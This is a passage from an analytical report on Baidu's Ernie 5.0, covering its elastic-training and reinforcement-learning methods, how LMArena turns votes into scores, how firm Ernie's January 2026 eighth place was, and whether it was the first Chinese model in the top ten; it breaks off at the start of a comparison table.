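Baidu then tried the method on Ernie 5.0-Exp, a large experimental model. It was somewhat weaker than the finished Ernie 5.0, which did better on five of the six tests Baidu reported for both.

In the first trial, Baidu cut the number of experts used per token to a quarter, with no further training. The model generated answers more than 15% faster, and its average score fell by about one point. The speed gain was modest, probably because each token still passes through every layer and the chips still exchange data, regardless of how many experts are used.

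The second trial combined all three kinds of elasticity. Baidu cut out a model with 35.8% of the total parameters and 53.7% of the active ones:

| Test | What it covers | Full model | A quarter of the experts per token | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 95.0 | 94.1 | 95.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 73.35 | 70.70 | 70.93 |
| TAU2 | Customer service with tools | 79.35 | 77.34 | 77.23 |
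| MMMU | University-level questions with images | 74.11 | 73.78 | 75.11 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 83.70 | 84.90 | 84.50 |
| VisualPuzzle | Visual puzzles | 59.93 | 57.98 | 60.39 |
| SimpleVQA | Factual questions about images | 63.40 | 62.19 | 62.86 |
| **Average** | | **75.55** | **74.43** | **75.17** |

The average drop of 0.38 points is small for a model that has lost almost two thirds of its parameters. The smaller model did slightly better on four tests, three of them with images, but lost more than two points on both programming and customer service, which are two of the main commercial uses of such models. With one training run per model and no margins of error, it's hard to tell how much these differences are due to chance.

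The savings could be considerable. If the same proportions applied to the finished Ernie 5.0, the smaller model would have about 860 billion parameters, of which at most 39 billion would be active. At one byte per parameter, its weights would fit on 11 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, compared with 30 for the full model. (A working system needs additional memory for users' requests.)

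After cutting out the smaller model, Baidu put it through the longer-context stages of pre-training and all of post-training, with the same data and methods as the full model. This extra training may have repaired much of the damage from the cut, so the result does not show that the smaller model could be used without it. Baidu also did not test whether an ordinary pruned model would recover just as well from the same training. The result therefore shows that a much smaller model can nearly match the large one after further training, but not that elastic training was the reason.

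The seven tests also cover only text and image input, not speech, video or image generation. Ernie 5.0's router concentrates images, video and audio on a narrower group of experts than it does text, so removing experts could affect those media differently from text.

Baidu has since used the method commercially. In May 2026, it released Ernie 5.1, a smaller model that it cut from Ernie 5.0, according to CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1 with pre-training cost at only 6% of industry* (2026). The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* points out that outsiders cannot check the claimed savings because Baidu kept the weights of both models closed.

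### How reinforcement learning works

Post-training began with examples of good answers to instructions, many with long chains of reasoning. Reinforcement learning followed, on tasks ranging from mathematics to using software tools. The model wrote several answers to each problem, automatic checkers scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

In the most common methods, an answer counts as better if it scores above the average of the model's answers to the same problem. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Training reinforces the correct answers, which are 0.75 above the average, and discourages the wrong ones, which are 0.25 below it.

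Post-training cut the model's word error rate on recorded Mandarin meetings from 22.85% to 7.36%, and the error rate of its own Mandarin speech from 3.41% to 1.35%. However, its score on spoken factual questions fell. These figures combine the effects of the examples and of reinforcement learning, so they don't show the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

### Why do long answers hold up training?

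Generating the model's answers takes more than 90% of the time in reinforcement learning. Most answers are short, but a few are much longer. If the system must finish a whole batch before updating the model, expensive chips sit idle while the model finishes one long answer.

Suppose a batch has 16 problems and one of them needs a very long answer. An earlier method called APRIL starts more answers than it needs and updates the model as soon as 16 are ready, so the problem with the long answer moves to a later batch. This keeps the chips busy but distorts the training, because short answers usually come from easy problems. The model trains on a run of easy problems and later a run of hard ones, which can make its learning less stable.

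Baidu's solution, the unbiased replay buffer, keeps the problems in their original order. While the eleventh answer is still in progress, idle chips start on problems 17 to 32 and store the results. The model learns from problems 1 to 16 first, and by the time it reaches the next batch, many of that batch's answers are ready. However, some stored answers come partly from a slightly older version of the model. Baidu did not report how much time the buffer saves.

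### Why did the answers lose their variety?

Reinforcement learning depends on the model trying different approaches. Researchers track this with entropy, which Baidu also used to measure the balance among experts. Here it measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and it is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of one. When entropy collapses early in training, the model keeps writing nearly the same answer and stops discovering better ones. Baidu found that this also weakened the model's ability to combine text, images and sound in its reasoning.

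Baidu blames two causes. The first is a mismatch between the program that writes the answers and the one that updates the model. They round numbers slightly differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In a mixture of experts, a tiny difference can even send a token to different experts. The second is that the model keeps training on easy problems it can already solve, which makes it more and more likely to answer in the same way.

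The first correction deals with the mismatch between the program that writes answers and the one that updates the model. For each token, Baidu divides the updating program's probability by the writing program's. A ratio near 1 means the two agree. At first, Baidu combined the ratios for a whole answer and discarded the answer if the result fell outside a set range, but this discarded too many answers and entropy collapsed quickly.

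For example, suppose an answer has three tokens with ratios of 1, 1 and 1.8, and the permitted range is 0.9 to 1.1. The combined ratio is the cube root of 1.8, or about 1.22, so the whole answer is discarded because of one token. Baidu's revised method checks each token separately and ignores only the third. Entropy remained stable with this change in Baidu's training curves. Baidu also reduced the mismatch at its source by using the same 8-bit calculations in both programs and by reusing the expert choices made when the model wrote the answer.

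The second correction deals with easy problems. Baidu records how often the model solves each problem. If the success rate is above a threshold and an answer has very low entropy, the system treats the answer as well learned and reduces its influence on the next update, possibly to zero. This shifts training toward problems the model still gets wrong. Baidu published no separate results for this correction, so only the first has direct evidence.

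### Hints for problems that the model never solves

Very hard problems create another difficulty. If all eight answers are wrong, they all score 0 and none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem, however often it tries.

Baidu therefore gives the model the problem together with the beginning of a worked solution. Its example is a competition question about the number of ways to join the 24 corners of a regular polygon in pairs with 12 segments of equal length. The hint restates the task and adds that the corners are evenly spaced on a circle, and the model has to continue from there. With a good start, the model is more likely to reach a correct answer at least once, and training can then reinforce that answer.

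The hints become shorter as training goes on. This formula sets the share of the worked reasoning that the model sees:

p(t) = p₀ × exp(−γ × t × s)

Here p₀ is the share at the start, t is the number of training rounds so far, and γ sets how fast the hints shrink. s is the model's success rate on the problem before reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of several attempts is right.

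Baidu did not publish its values, so this example uses p₀ = 0.5, γ = 0.01 and s = 0.2. After 100 rounds, the share is 0.5 × exp(−0.2), or about 0.41. If the worked reasoning is 2,000 tokens long, the hint is the first 819. After 500 rounds, the share is 0.5 × exp(−1), or about 0.18, and the hint is 368 tokens. For an easier problem with s = 0.8, the share falls to 0.22 after 100 rounds.

Under this formula, if the model never solved a problem at the start, s is 0, so the exponent is also 0 and the hint always stays at half of the reasoning. Yet Baidu designed the method for these hardest problems, and says that the model eventually solves them without help. Baidu may have used a small minimum value for s, or made so many attempts that s was rarely exactly 0, but it mentions neither.

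Baidu writes that hints shrink as the model improves, but s is fixed at the start, so the hint for a given problem shrinks at the same rate whether or not the model is getting better at it. Baidu published no comparison of training with and without hints.

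## How does LMArena rank models, and how firm was eighth place?

LMArena ranks models by its visitors' votes, whereas Baidu itself ran most of the tests described so far. In mid-January 2026, Ernie 5.0 had 1,460 points on LMArena, with a margin of error of about nine points. Seven models scored higher, but probably only the top two or three did so by more than the margins of error.

This ranking covers only written conversation. LMArena ranks models separately for images, video and other tasks, so eighth place doesn't reflect Ernie 5.0's ability to handle pictures, video and speech, which sets it apart from most of its rivals.

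### From a vote to a score

A visitor to LMArena types a prompt and sees two answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of votes on the site, the visitor can keep chatting with both models before picking a winner, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers. The site shows the models' names only after the visitor votes. It also chooses which two models to show, so a visitor who favours Baidu can't request Ernie.

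LMArena discards some votes before ranking models, according to the site's *Leaderboard Changelog* (Arena, 2026). It limits how often the same common prompt can count, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also drops conversations in which the visitor tried to make a model reveal its name, which account for less than 4%. Since September 2025, it has also removed votes from people whose choices look arbitrary.

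The remaining votes go into a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of many two-sided contests into scores. It rests on one formula:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here p is the probability that model A beats model B when the voter picks a winner, and R_A and R_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%. If A leads by 10 points, the exponent is −10/400, or −0.025, and p is 1/(1 + 10^−0.025), or 51.4%. A lead of 28 points gives about 54%, and 100 points gives 64%. Few users would notice a 10-point difference in their own conversations.

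LMArena calculates the models' scores from the votes. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 55 of 100. Rearranged, the formula gives the gap between two scores as 400 × log₁₀(wins/losses), so A leads B by about 70 points and B leads C by about 35. A is therefore about 105 points ahead of C and should win about 65% of their contests, even if no one has voted on that pairing.

With hundreds of models, no set of scores fits all the results perfectly, so LMArena's software finds the scores that make the recorded votes as likely as possible, counting a tie as half a win for each side. It also gives less weight to pairings that occur very often, so that the most frequently shown models don't dominate the result. LMArena published this software in December 2025, along with an example that calculates a ranking from public voting data.

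A score of 1,460 has no fixed meaning, because only the differences between models' scores matter. Better models also keep arriving. According to Arena, the average score of the top five text models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 by April 2026.

### Style and subject

Voters often favour long answers with headings, bold type and lists, even when the content is no better. LMArena's correction for this, called style control, adds a term to the formula:

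p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A − s) / 400))

The new term, s, is A's advantage from style, in points. The software estimates from the votes how much each feature of style is worth. If A's longer answers are worth 20 points and A wins as often as a model with a 30-point lead would, only 10 points count towards its score. In August 2025, LMArena chose the ordinary formula as the default for its search ranking because style had different effects there. This implies that style control was already the default for text.

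The site also ranks models by subject, using only the votes on prompts that a language model has sorted into that category. When Arena (2025) replaced Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek-V3 for this task, the mix of categories changed. For example, DeepSeek-V3 assigned fewer prompts to the instruction-following category. The boundaries of a category such as mathematics therefore depend partly on which model sorts the prompts.

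### What was Ernie's result in January?

LMArena added Ernie-5.0-0110 to the text ranking on 14 January 2026. A day later, it stood eighth with 1,460 points. MUFG's *AI Weekly 4 10 Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026), a bank's newsletter, reproduced the top ten as of 16 January. The last column below comes from the changelog:

| Rank | Model | Joined the text ranking |
|---|---|---|
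| 1 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 |
| 2 | Grok 4.1 Thinking (xAI) | 17 November 2025 |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 17 December 2025 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking (Anthropic) | 26 November 2025 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 26 November 2025 |
| 6 | Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 17 November 2025 |
| 7 | Gemini 3 Flash Thinking (Google) | 17 December 2025 |
| 8 | Ernie-5.0-0110 (Baidu) | 14 January 2026 |
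| 9 | GPT-5.1 High (OpenAI) | 19 November 2025 |
| 10 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2 October 2025 |

("Thinking" and "High" mark versions that reason for longer before they answer.)

In mathematics, The Decoder reported that Ernie 5.0 came second in the world, behind only GPT-5.2 (High).

The vote count and margin of error come from a weaker source, AI CERTs' *ERNIE-5.0 cracks global top-10 leaderboard*. It gives a margin of ±9 from 4,813 votes for the overall score, and a mathematics score of 1,487 ± 32 from 315 votes. The article carries a warning that some of its content may be AI-written, and parts of it are wrong or doubtful. It dates the ranking to 12 January, two days before LMArena added the model. It also puts GPT-5.2 (High) first overall with 1,534 points, although that model does not appear in MUFG's top ten.

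The margins are plausible because they fit the one for Ernie's first preview, which was ±13 from 2,132 votes in November. A margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. With 4,813 votes, it should fall to 13 × √(2,132/4,813), or about 9. With 315 votes, it should grow to about 34, close to the reported 32.

### Which differences exceeded the margin of error?

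LMArena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score. If the site repeated the voting many times with the same kinds of visitors and prompts, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true score. The interval accounts for chance, but not for any bias in who votes or what they ask.

For Ernie 5.0, the interval ran from 1,451 to 1,469. When two models' intervals don't overlap, the difference between their scores is probably real. A less strict test combines the two margins. If one score has a margin of 9 and the other a margin of 4, the margin for the difference is √(9² + 4²), or about 10 points.

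The Decoder and MUFG gave the order of the leading models but not the scores of Ernie's neighbours. Those scores should be in the ranking history that Arena released in April 2026. Scores from other months give a rough idea of the gaps. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of the ranking from about March 2026, has later scores for two of the models above Ernie. Aigazine, an online magazine, reported the leading score from November, and Pandaily reported the December score of another Ernie preview:

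| Compared with | Its score | Ernie-5.0-0110 | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,486 ± 4 (about March) | 26 points behind | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,475 ± 4 (about March) | 15 points behind | Yes, narrowly |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,452 (November) | 8 points ahead | No |
| Ernie Preview-1203 | 1,451 (December) | 9 points ahead | No |
| Ernie Preview-1022 | 1,432 ± 13 (November) | 28 points ahead | Yes |

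Gemini 3 Pro was clearly ahead of Ernie. By the formula, its 26-point lead means it would win about 54 of every 100 decisive votes between the two. Gemini 3 Flash was probably ahead too, but the gap between its interval and Ernie's was only two points, and its score could easily have been a few points different in January.

The four models in fourth to seventh place scored between Gemini 3 Flash and Ernie. If Gemini 3 Flash was near 1,475 in January, all four were within 15 points of Ernie, and most or all of their intervals probably overlapped Ernie's. Ernie's true position could therefore have been as high as about fourth. It could also have been lower than eighth, since The Decoder described Ernie as level with ninth-place GPT-5.1 (High).

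Ernie's lead over the other Chinese models is harder to assess. The Decoder reported that the next-highest was GLM-4.7, which LMArena had added only on 31 December, and MUFG's list shows that it ranked eleventh or lower. If GLM-4.7's margin of error was also about ±9 points, Ernie needed a lead of about 13 points for the difference to be clear. Neither source reported the size of the lead, so first place among Chinese models was the best estimate from the votes rather than an established fact.

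Second place in mathematics was much less certain. With a margin of ±32, the score could be anywhere from 1,455 to 1,519. That range could cover many places in the ranking, and 315 votes are too few to distinguish models only 10 or 20 points apart. Mathematics benchmarks, which have correct answers, are a better basis for that comparison.

### Why did a higher score bring a lower rank?

LMArena added the first preview, Preview-1022, to its text ranking on 7 November 2025. Aigazine reported that it tied for second place with 1,432 points. The finished version scored 28 points more but came eighth, because LMArena had changed how it assigned ranks and seven strong new rivals had arrived.

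Under the old rule, models could share a rank, because a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own. The preview's interval ran from 1,419 to 1,445. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 1,452 points, and if its margin of error was six points or less, its interval lay entirely above the preview's. Several Claude and GPT models scored between 1,436 and 1,448, but their intervals overlapped with the preview's. Only Gemini therefore counted as ahead, which made the preview joint second. By score alone, it would have been fourth at best.

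Arena (2026) dates the new rule to 14 November 2025, a week after the preview appeared. Since then, each model has had its own rank, based only on its score. Arena now shows possible ties in a separate "rank spread", which runs from the best rank that the intervals allow to the worst. The best rank uses the same calculation as the old rule. That makes it possible to compare November and January in both ways:

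| | Preview-1022, November | Ernie-5.0-0110, January |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by score alone | Fourth at best | Eighth |
| Best rank the interval allowed | Second | About fourth |

(The estimate of fourth place relies on the scores from about March.)

The new rule explains only part of the change, since Ernie's position fell by either method. The rest is due to new rivals, as all seven models above Ernie in January had joined the ranking after 7 November. Every model that was there when the preview arrived was now either below Ernie or gone from the list, so the January version would have been first without the newcomers.

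Arena left the scores and intervals unchanged when it introduced the new ranks, so rescaling was not the cause. But on 13 January, a day before it added Ernie-5.0-0110, it started applying its filters more consistently. It reported only minimal changes in the rankings, though it warned that scores based on few votes could move more.

The 28-point gain from the first preview to the January version was probably real, because it exceeds the two scores' combined margin of error, √(13² + 9²), or about 16 points. But under the formula, a 28-point lead corresponds to only about 54% of the decisive votes between them. The last nine points, gained since Preview-1203 in December, could be due to chance.

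### What did "The Leaderboard Illusion" criticise?

A company can try several versions of a model on LMArena before choosing one to release. In April 2025, researchers from Cohere Labs, AI2, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions argued that this and other practices favoured large companies. Their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. The stakes were high, since the scores influenced billions of dollars of investment, as Willison noted in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025). (Chatbot Arena was the site's earlier name.)

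The researchers found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If a company tests many versions and publishes only the best score, some of that score will be luck. For example, if ten equally good versions each have a margin of error of ±9 points, the highest score will be about seven points too high on average.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that LMArena's data went mostly to a few companies. It estimated that Google received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers can use this data to learn what visitors ask and which answers they like. In one experiment, training on data from the site improved a model's win rate on a related test by up to 112%. The site had also stopped showing many models without announcing it, so those models received no new votes.

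LMArena scores can mislead. Meta had earlier entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to voters, and did not make this clear. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted on 8 April, LMArena said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". The site released more than 2,000 of the contests for public inspection, added the public version of the model and tightened its rules.

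LMArena disputed much of the paper. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the company made these points:

- The paper's suggestion that private testing could add 100 points or more came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. By LMArena's own analysis, 50 tests with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and the effect would disappear as new votes came in.
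- Any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and the policy had been public since March 2024. Cohere itself had tested nine models before release in early 2025.
- The 112% gain came from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as the judge, so it didn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.
- Open models made up 40.9% of the site's models by its own statistics. The paper had put the share of open-source models at 8.8%, which left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma.

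The reply is convincing on luck, since new votes do correct a lucky score and LMArena's 11 points are in line with the size of its margins. But a company that tests 50 versions also learns which kinds of answers voters prefer, and it can train the next version to write more of them. New votes won't correct the resulting gain, because the model has become better at winning votes. In its reply, LMArena treats such gains as real improvements. They are for users who share the voters' tastes, but perhaps not for someone who needs a correct answer to a specialised question.

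LMArena accepted some of the criticism. It promised to mark retired models clearly and to call a score provisional when a company had tested more than ten versions at once. In September 2025, it introduced a "preliminary" label for any model it had tested anonymously before release, which stays until the model has collected enough votes after release. The November score for Ernie's preview had this label.

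### How far does this apply to Baidu?

LMArena listed four dated versions of Ernie 5.0 in its text ranking within ten weeks:

| Version | Joined the text ranking | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview-1022 | 7 November 2025 | 1,432 |
| Preview-1103 | 9 December 2025 | – |
| Preview-1203 | 22 December 2025 | 1,451 |
| 0110 | 14 January 2026 | 1,460 |

Two more previews, dated 20 November and 20 December, appeared in the ranking for questions about images.

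These entries were public, unlike the private tests that *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised. The reported scores also rose with each version, as one would expect if Baidu kept improving the model. If all four versions had been equally good, picking the best would have added only about five points. That is too little to explain the 28-point rise, though it could have been enough to lift Ernie above GPT-5.1 (High).

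LMArena publishes results only for publicly available models, so the number of versions Baidu tested privately is unknown. LMArena estimates that even 50 private tests would have added only about 11 points. But Baidu also had ten weeks of public results, which it could have used to adapt the model to voters' tastes. It had tuned Preview-1022 for text from the start. It is impossible to tell from the scores how much of the later improvement came from adapting to voters.

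The score on 15 January also came early, a week before the formal release. If the label 0110 means that Baidu finished this version on 10 January, the score was based on less than a week of votes. The label no longer includes the word "preview", which suggests that Baidu meant to release this version. That is somewhat reassuring after the Llama 4 case, but it doesn't prove that Ernie's users got exactly the model that voters judged when it was released on 22 January.

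### Later studies of the votes

Later research looked at how easily a few votes can change the order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top of a ranking. This was a worst case, because the votes removed were the ones that affected the ranking most. The study found similar weaknesses in rankings for images, web design and search. It also describes an earlier experiment in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the leading places. Other researchers found that an attacker could often recognise an anonymous model from its answers and then vote for or against it.

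A new entry such as Ernie 5.0 is especially sensitive to extra votes because it has few. If it won about half of its 4,813 contests, another 55 wins would have raised its score by roughly four points, enough to change places with a close neighbour. This is not evidence that anyone planted votes for Ernie.

How firm a ranking is depends on who votes as well as how many people vote. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) compared seven collections of contests, including 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench, a smaller collection with expert judges, proved much more robust than the crowdsourced ones. *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026) also concluded that rankings based on preferences are vulnerable to manipulation.

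*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that rankings like Arena's reward answers that seem helpful and put little weight on whether they are accurate, honest or safe. A visitor who asks about an unfamiliar subject may well prefer a confident mistake to a cautious correct answer. Style control doesn't solve this problem, because it adjusts only for the form of an answer. In July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that also takes factual accuracy into account.

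*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* found that voters' standards rose over time, so the same model can seem worse to later voters. This should affect how often voters reject both answers more than which of the two they choose, but it is another reason to be careful with small differences between scores from November, January and March.

### Which biases did Arena correct in May 2026?

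In March 2026, Arena began an experiment with visitors who had chosen to chat with a single model. It turned 10% of these sessions into contests between two randomly chosen models, and from 12 May it counted the resulting votes in its rankings. The conversations had more context, longer questions and harder tasks than those behind ordinary votes, and each vote had a winner.

Arena found two biases in these votes. Visitors favoured Model A, the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, perhaps because those models' answers fitted the conversation better. If a visitor had begun with a Google model, for example, another Google model had an advantage over Ernie.

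Arena corrected for both biases the same way it corrected for style, by adding terms to the formula and estimating them from the votes. If the left-hand position is worth five points, for example, Model A should win slightly more often than the scores alone would predict, and those extra wins don't raise its score. Arena applied the corrections to its rankings for text, images, search and documents. The experiment began two months after Ernie placed eighth, so these votes could not have affected the January result.

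## Was it the first Chinese model in the global top ten?

Ernie 5.0 was not the first. Chinese models had been reaching LMArena's top ten since at least February 2024, almost two years before it came eighth. The January result was unusual because no other Chinese model was in the top ten that day.

Reports of the result mixed up three claims:

- **Ernie 5.0 was the highest-ranked Chinese model on 15 January 2026.** This is true of the published order. The Decoder used this wording.
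- **It was the only Chinese model in the top ten that day.** This is also true. AI CERTs called it "the only Chinese system inside the global top ten", and the list that MUFG reproduced a day later shows nine American models around it.
- **It was the first Chinese model ever to reach the top ten.** This is false, and LMArena's own announcements are enough to refute it.

### Earlier Chinese models in the top ten

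LunarCrush's *@lmarena_ai lmarena.ai (formerly lmsys.org)* preserves many of the X posts in which LMArena used to announce new results. On 15 February 2024, LMArena announced that Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B had entered the top ten with more than 5,000 votes. Qwen Max followed in May. In October, Yi-Lightning, from the Beijing start-up 01.AI, and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus were in the top ten at the same time. DeepSeek-V3 ranked seventh at the end of the year.

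With later reports and copies of the ranking, the record looks like this:

| Date | Model | Overall rank | Rank with style control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2024 | Qwen1.5-72B (Alibaba) | Top ten | – | – |
| 8 May 2024 | Qwen Max (Alibaba) | Top ten | – | – |
| 15 October 2024 | Yi-Lightning (01.AI) | 6 | 9 | – |
| 15 October 2024 | GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu AI) | 9 | 15 | – |
| 30 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | – | – |
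| 24 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | Joint 1 | 1,357 |
| 25 June 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Joint 3 | 6 | 1,424 |
| 24 September 2025 | Qwen3-Max-Preview (Alibaba) | 3 | Included | – |
| November 2025 | Ernie 5.0 Preview-1022 (Baidu) | Joint 2 | Included | 1,432 |

(The last two ranks probably include style control already. Scores from different years are not comparable.)

The score and overall rank for DeepSeek-R1 come from AI Code to Success's *How DeepSeek‑R1 Is Challenging OpenAI’s o1 and Shaping the AI Landscape*, which misprints the year as 2024. LMArena's posts show that R1 joined the site on 20 January 2025. Four days later, it shared first place with OpenAI's o1 on hard prompts with style control.

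The June figures come from a copy of the ranking in *Model Leaderboard* (2025), published by Cherry Studio, which makes a desktop app for AI models. The DeepSeek model in that copy was almost certainly R1-0528, the May update of R1. *LMArena's latest list*, from aifun.cc, ranked R1-0528 sixth, which matches the DeepSeek model's rank with style control.

GMT8 Press' *Alibaba releases Qwen3-Max, surpassing GPT5 in performance* (2025) reports that Qwen3-Max-Preview ranked third. Geekflare's *Alibaba’s New AI Model Outperforms GPT-5-Chat on Global Leaderboard* also puts it in the top three. Both articles covered the launch of the finished Qwen3-Max and may have taken the rank from Alibaba, so they are weaker evidence than LMArena's posts.

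GLM-4.6 is a less certain case. Aigazine (2025) reported that it led LMArena's list of open models in early October 2025 with 1,422 points, ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking with 1,419 and a Qwen3 model with 1,418. That list left out closed models, so it doesn't show where GLM-4.6 ranked overall. But GLM-4.6 may well have been in the overall top ten too, since its score was only ten points below the one that earned Ernie's preview a tie for second a month later.

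The answer does not depend on Kimi K2 or on Qwen2.5-Max, Alibaba's leading model of early 2025. Arena says Kimi K2 entered the text ranking on 17 July 2025 but does not give its rank.

### Were the earlier places easier to get?

Ernie 5.0 was not the first Chinese model in the global top ten. Qwen1.5-72B was in LMArena's top ten in February 2024, when the leaderboard had just over 30 models and the top ten included almost a third of them. By January 2026, the leaderboard had hundreds of models, so Ernie 5.0's eighth place was a more selective result.

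The old ranks also allowed ties, and several models shared third place in June 2025. The DeepSeek model would have made the top ten with or without ties. By score alone, it was fifth on 25 June, behind models with 1,477, 1,446, 1,428 and 1,428 points.

Style control moves GLM-4-Plus out of the top ten, from ninth to fifteenth, but Yi-Lightning drops only to ninth and DeepSeek-R1 rises from third to joint first. Yi-Lightning and the DeepSeek model of June 2025 also had more votes, with more than 13,000 and 11,871 respectively, than Ernie 5.0 had in January, with 4,813.

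DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest counterexample. It ranked third on LMArena almost a year before Ernie ranked eighth, and even higher once the site corrected for style. LMArena already compared many models when R1 ranked third.

Baidu's own preview is a weaker candidate, because its tie for second in November owed much to its wide margin of error. Later that month, *Baidu’s Multimodal Bids* placed Ernie 5.0 behind the leading models on LMArena, including Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2-Thinking. By then, Google had released Gemini 3 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.1. The article gives no ranks, but it suggests that Ernie was not yet the leading Chinese model.

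Ernie was the only Chinese model in the top ten partly because it had improved and partly because newer American models, including the seven above it, had pushed its Chinese rivals down. Alibaba had a model in third place in September 2025 but none in the top ten by mid-January.

### Did an Ernie preview lead the world in December?

Three weeks earlier, on 24 December 2025, Pandaily had reported, almost certainly wrongly, that Preview-1203 had taken first place in the text ranking with 1,451 points, "becoming the first Chinese model to lead globally".

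Only three other models joined the text ranking between 22 December, when Preview-1203 arrived, and 14 January, when Ernie-5.0-0110 did: Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, a preview of MiniMax-M2.1, and GLM-4.7. None of them was in the top ten in mid-January, so the seven models above Ernie then were already ranked when Preview-1203 arrived. If Preview-1203's 1,451 points had put it ahead of those seven in December, Ernie-5.0-0110's 1,460 should have done the same three weeks later.

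Scores from February point the same way. Cherry Studio's *Model Rankings* (2026) has a copy of the ranking from 11 February, with five of those seven models:

| Model | Score on 11 February 2026 | Points above 1,451 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,486 ± 4 | 35 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 1,475 ± 4 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,472 ± 5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | 1,471 ± 5 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,467 ± 4 | 16 |

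Preview-1203 could have led in December only if all five had gained between 16 and 35 points in seven weeks, which is very unlikely even allowing for LMArena's data clean-up on 13 January. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leader in early November, had already scored one point more than Preview-1203.

A tie for first doesn't fit the scores either. If the preview's margin of error was ten points, which is typical for a new entry, its interval reached up to 1,461. The lowest interval in the table, Claude Opus 4.5's, starts at 1,463. If the scores were similar in December, all five models were clearly ahead of the preview, which could have been sixth at best even under the old rule. By score alone, it was probably eighth or lower.

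Someone most likely mistook a national ranking for a global one. A score of 1,451 could easily have been the best among Chinese models, since GLM-4.6 had scored 1,422 in October and GLM-4.7 was not yet ranked. Pandaily's article also gives a national ranking, placing Ernie first in China for visual understanding. In Chinese, "first in the country" is 国内第一, and dropping the first two characters leaves only "first". Pandaily credited the report to another site, AIbase, so either site could have made the mistake.

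Ernie may instead have led a single category. Pandaily mentioned its strength in creative writing and complex instructions, which have their own rankings. A model can rank far higher in one category than overall, as DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did in June 2024, when it was fourth in coding and twentieth in the main ranking. But a score of 1,451 falls between the overall scores of Ernie's November and January versions, so a misread national ranking is the better explanation.

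The headline may still be right that Ernie had surpassed GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 was not in the top ten in mid-January, so surpassing it did not by itself put Ernie near the top. The article also named Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1 as models Ernie had beaten, but not Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 or Claude Opus 4.5.

### How "only" could become "first"

AI CERTs described Ernie 5.0 as "first among Chinese entries", meaning that it ranked above the others. Rewording this as "the first Chinese entry" changes the meaning from highest-ranked to earliest. The same article said that Ernie "just became" the only Chinese system in the top ten, which makes it sound as if no Chinese model had been there before.

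Checking the ranking would not have exposed the mistake, because the page shows the current order and older models fall as better ones arrive. LMArena also removes some older models, and announced in August 2024 that it would hide those close to retirement from the default view. A reporter who looked at the top ten in January 2026 would have found one Chinese model and no sign that Yi-Lightning and DeepSeek-R1 had once ranked there.

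News sites also lose small qualifications when they rewrite announcements. In November, Baidu's developer account announced that Preview-1022 had joined the text ranking. Aigazine opened its report by saying the model had "landed the No. 2 position worldwide", and mentioned the tie only in a list of figures further down. In its October article, the magazine described GLM-4.6 as "developed with MIT", apparently mistaking the MIT licence under which Zhipu released the model for a partnership with the university.

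The evidence supports saying that Ernie 5.0 was the only Chinese model in the top ten of LMArena's text ranking on 15 January 2026, but not that it was the first Chinese model to reach the top ten.

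## How did it compare with GLM-4.7, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi on other tests?

In published tests, Ernie 5.0 was unusually good at recalling facts and following instructions. It was weaker at contest mathematics and programming, where Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot had put much of their effort.

Most of these scores come from the companies themselves, which tested their models under different conditions, so a gap of a point or two between two companies' figures means little.

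### The Chinese flagships in January 2026

| Model | Released | Parameters (total / active) | Weights | Price per million tokens (input / output) | What the maker stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
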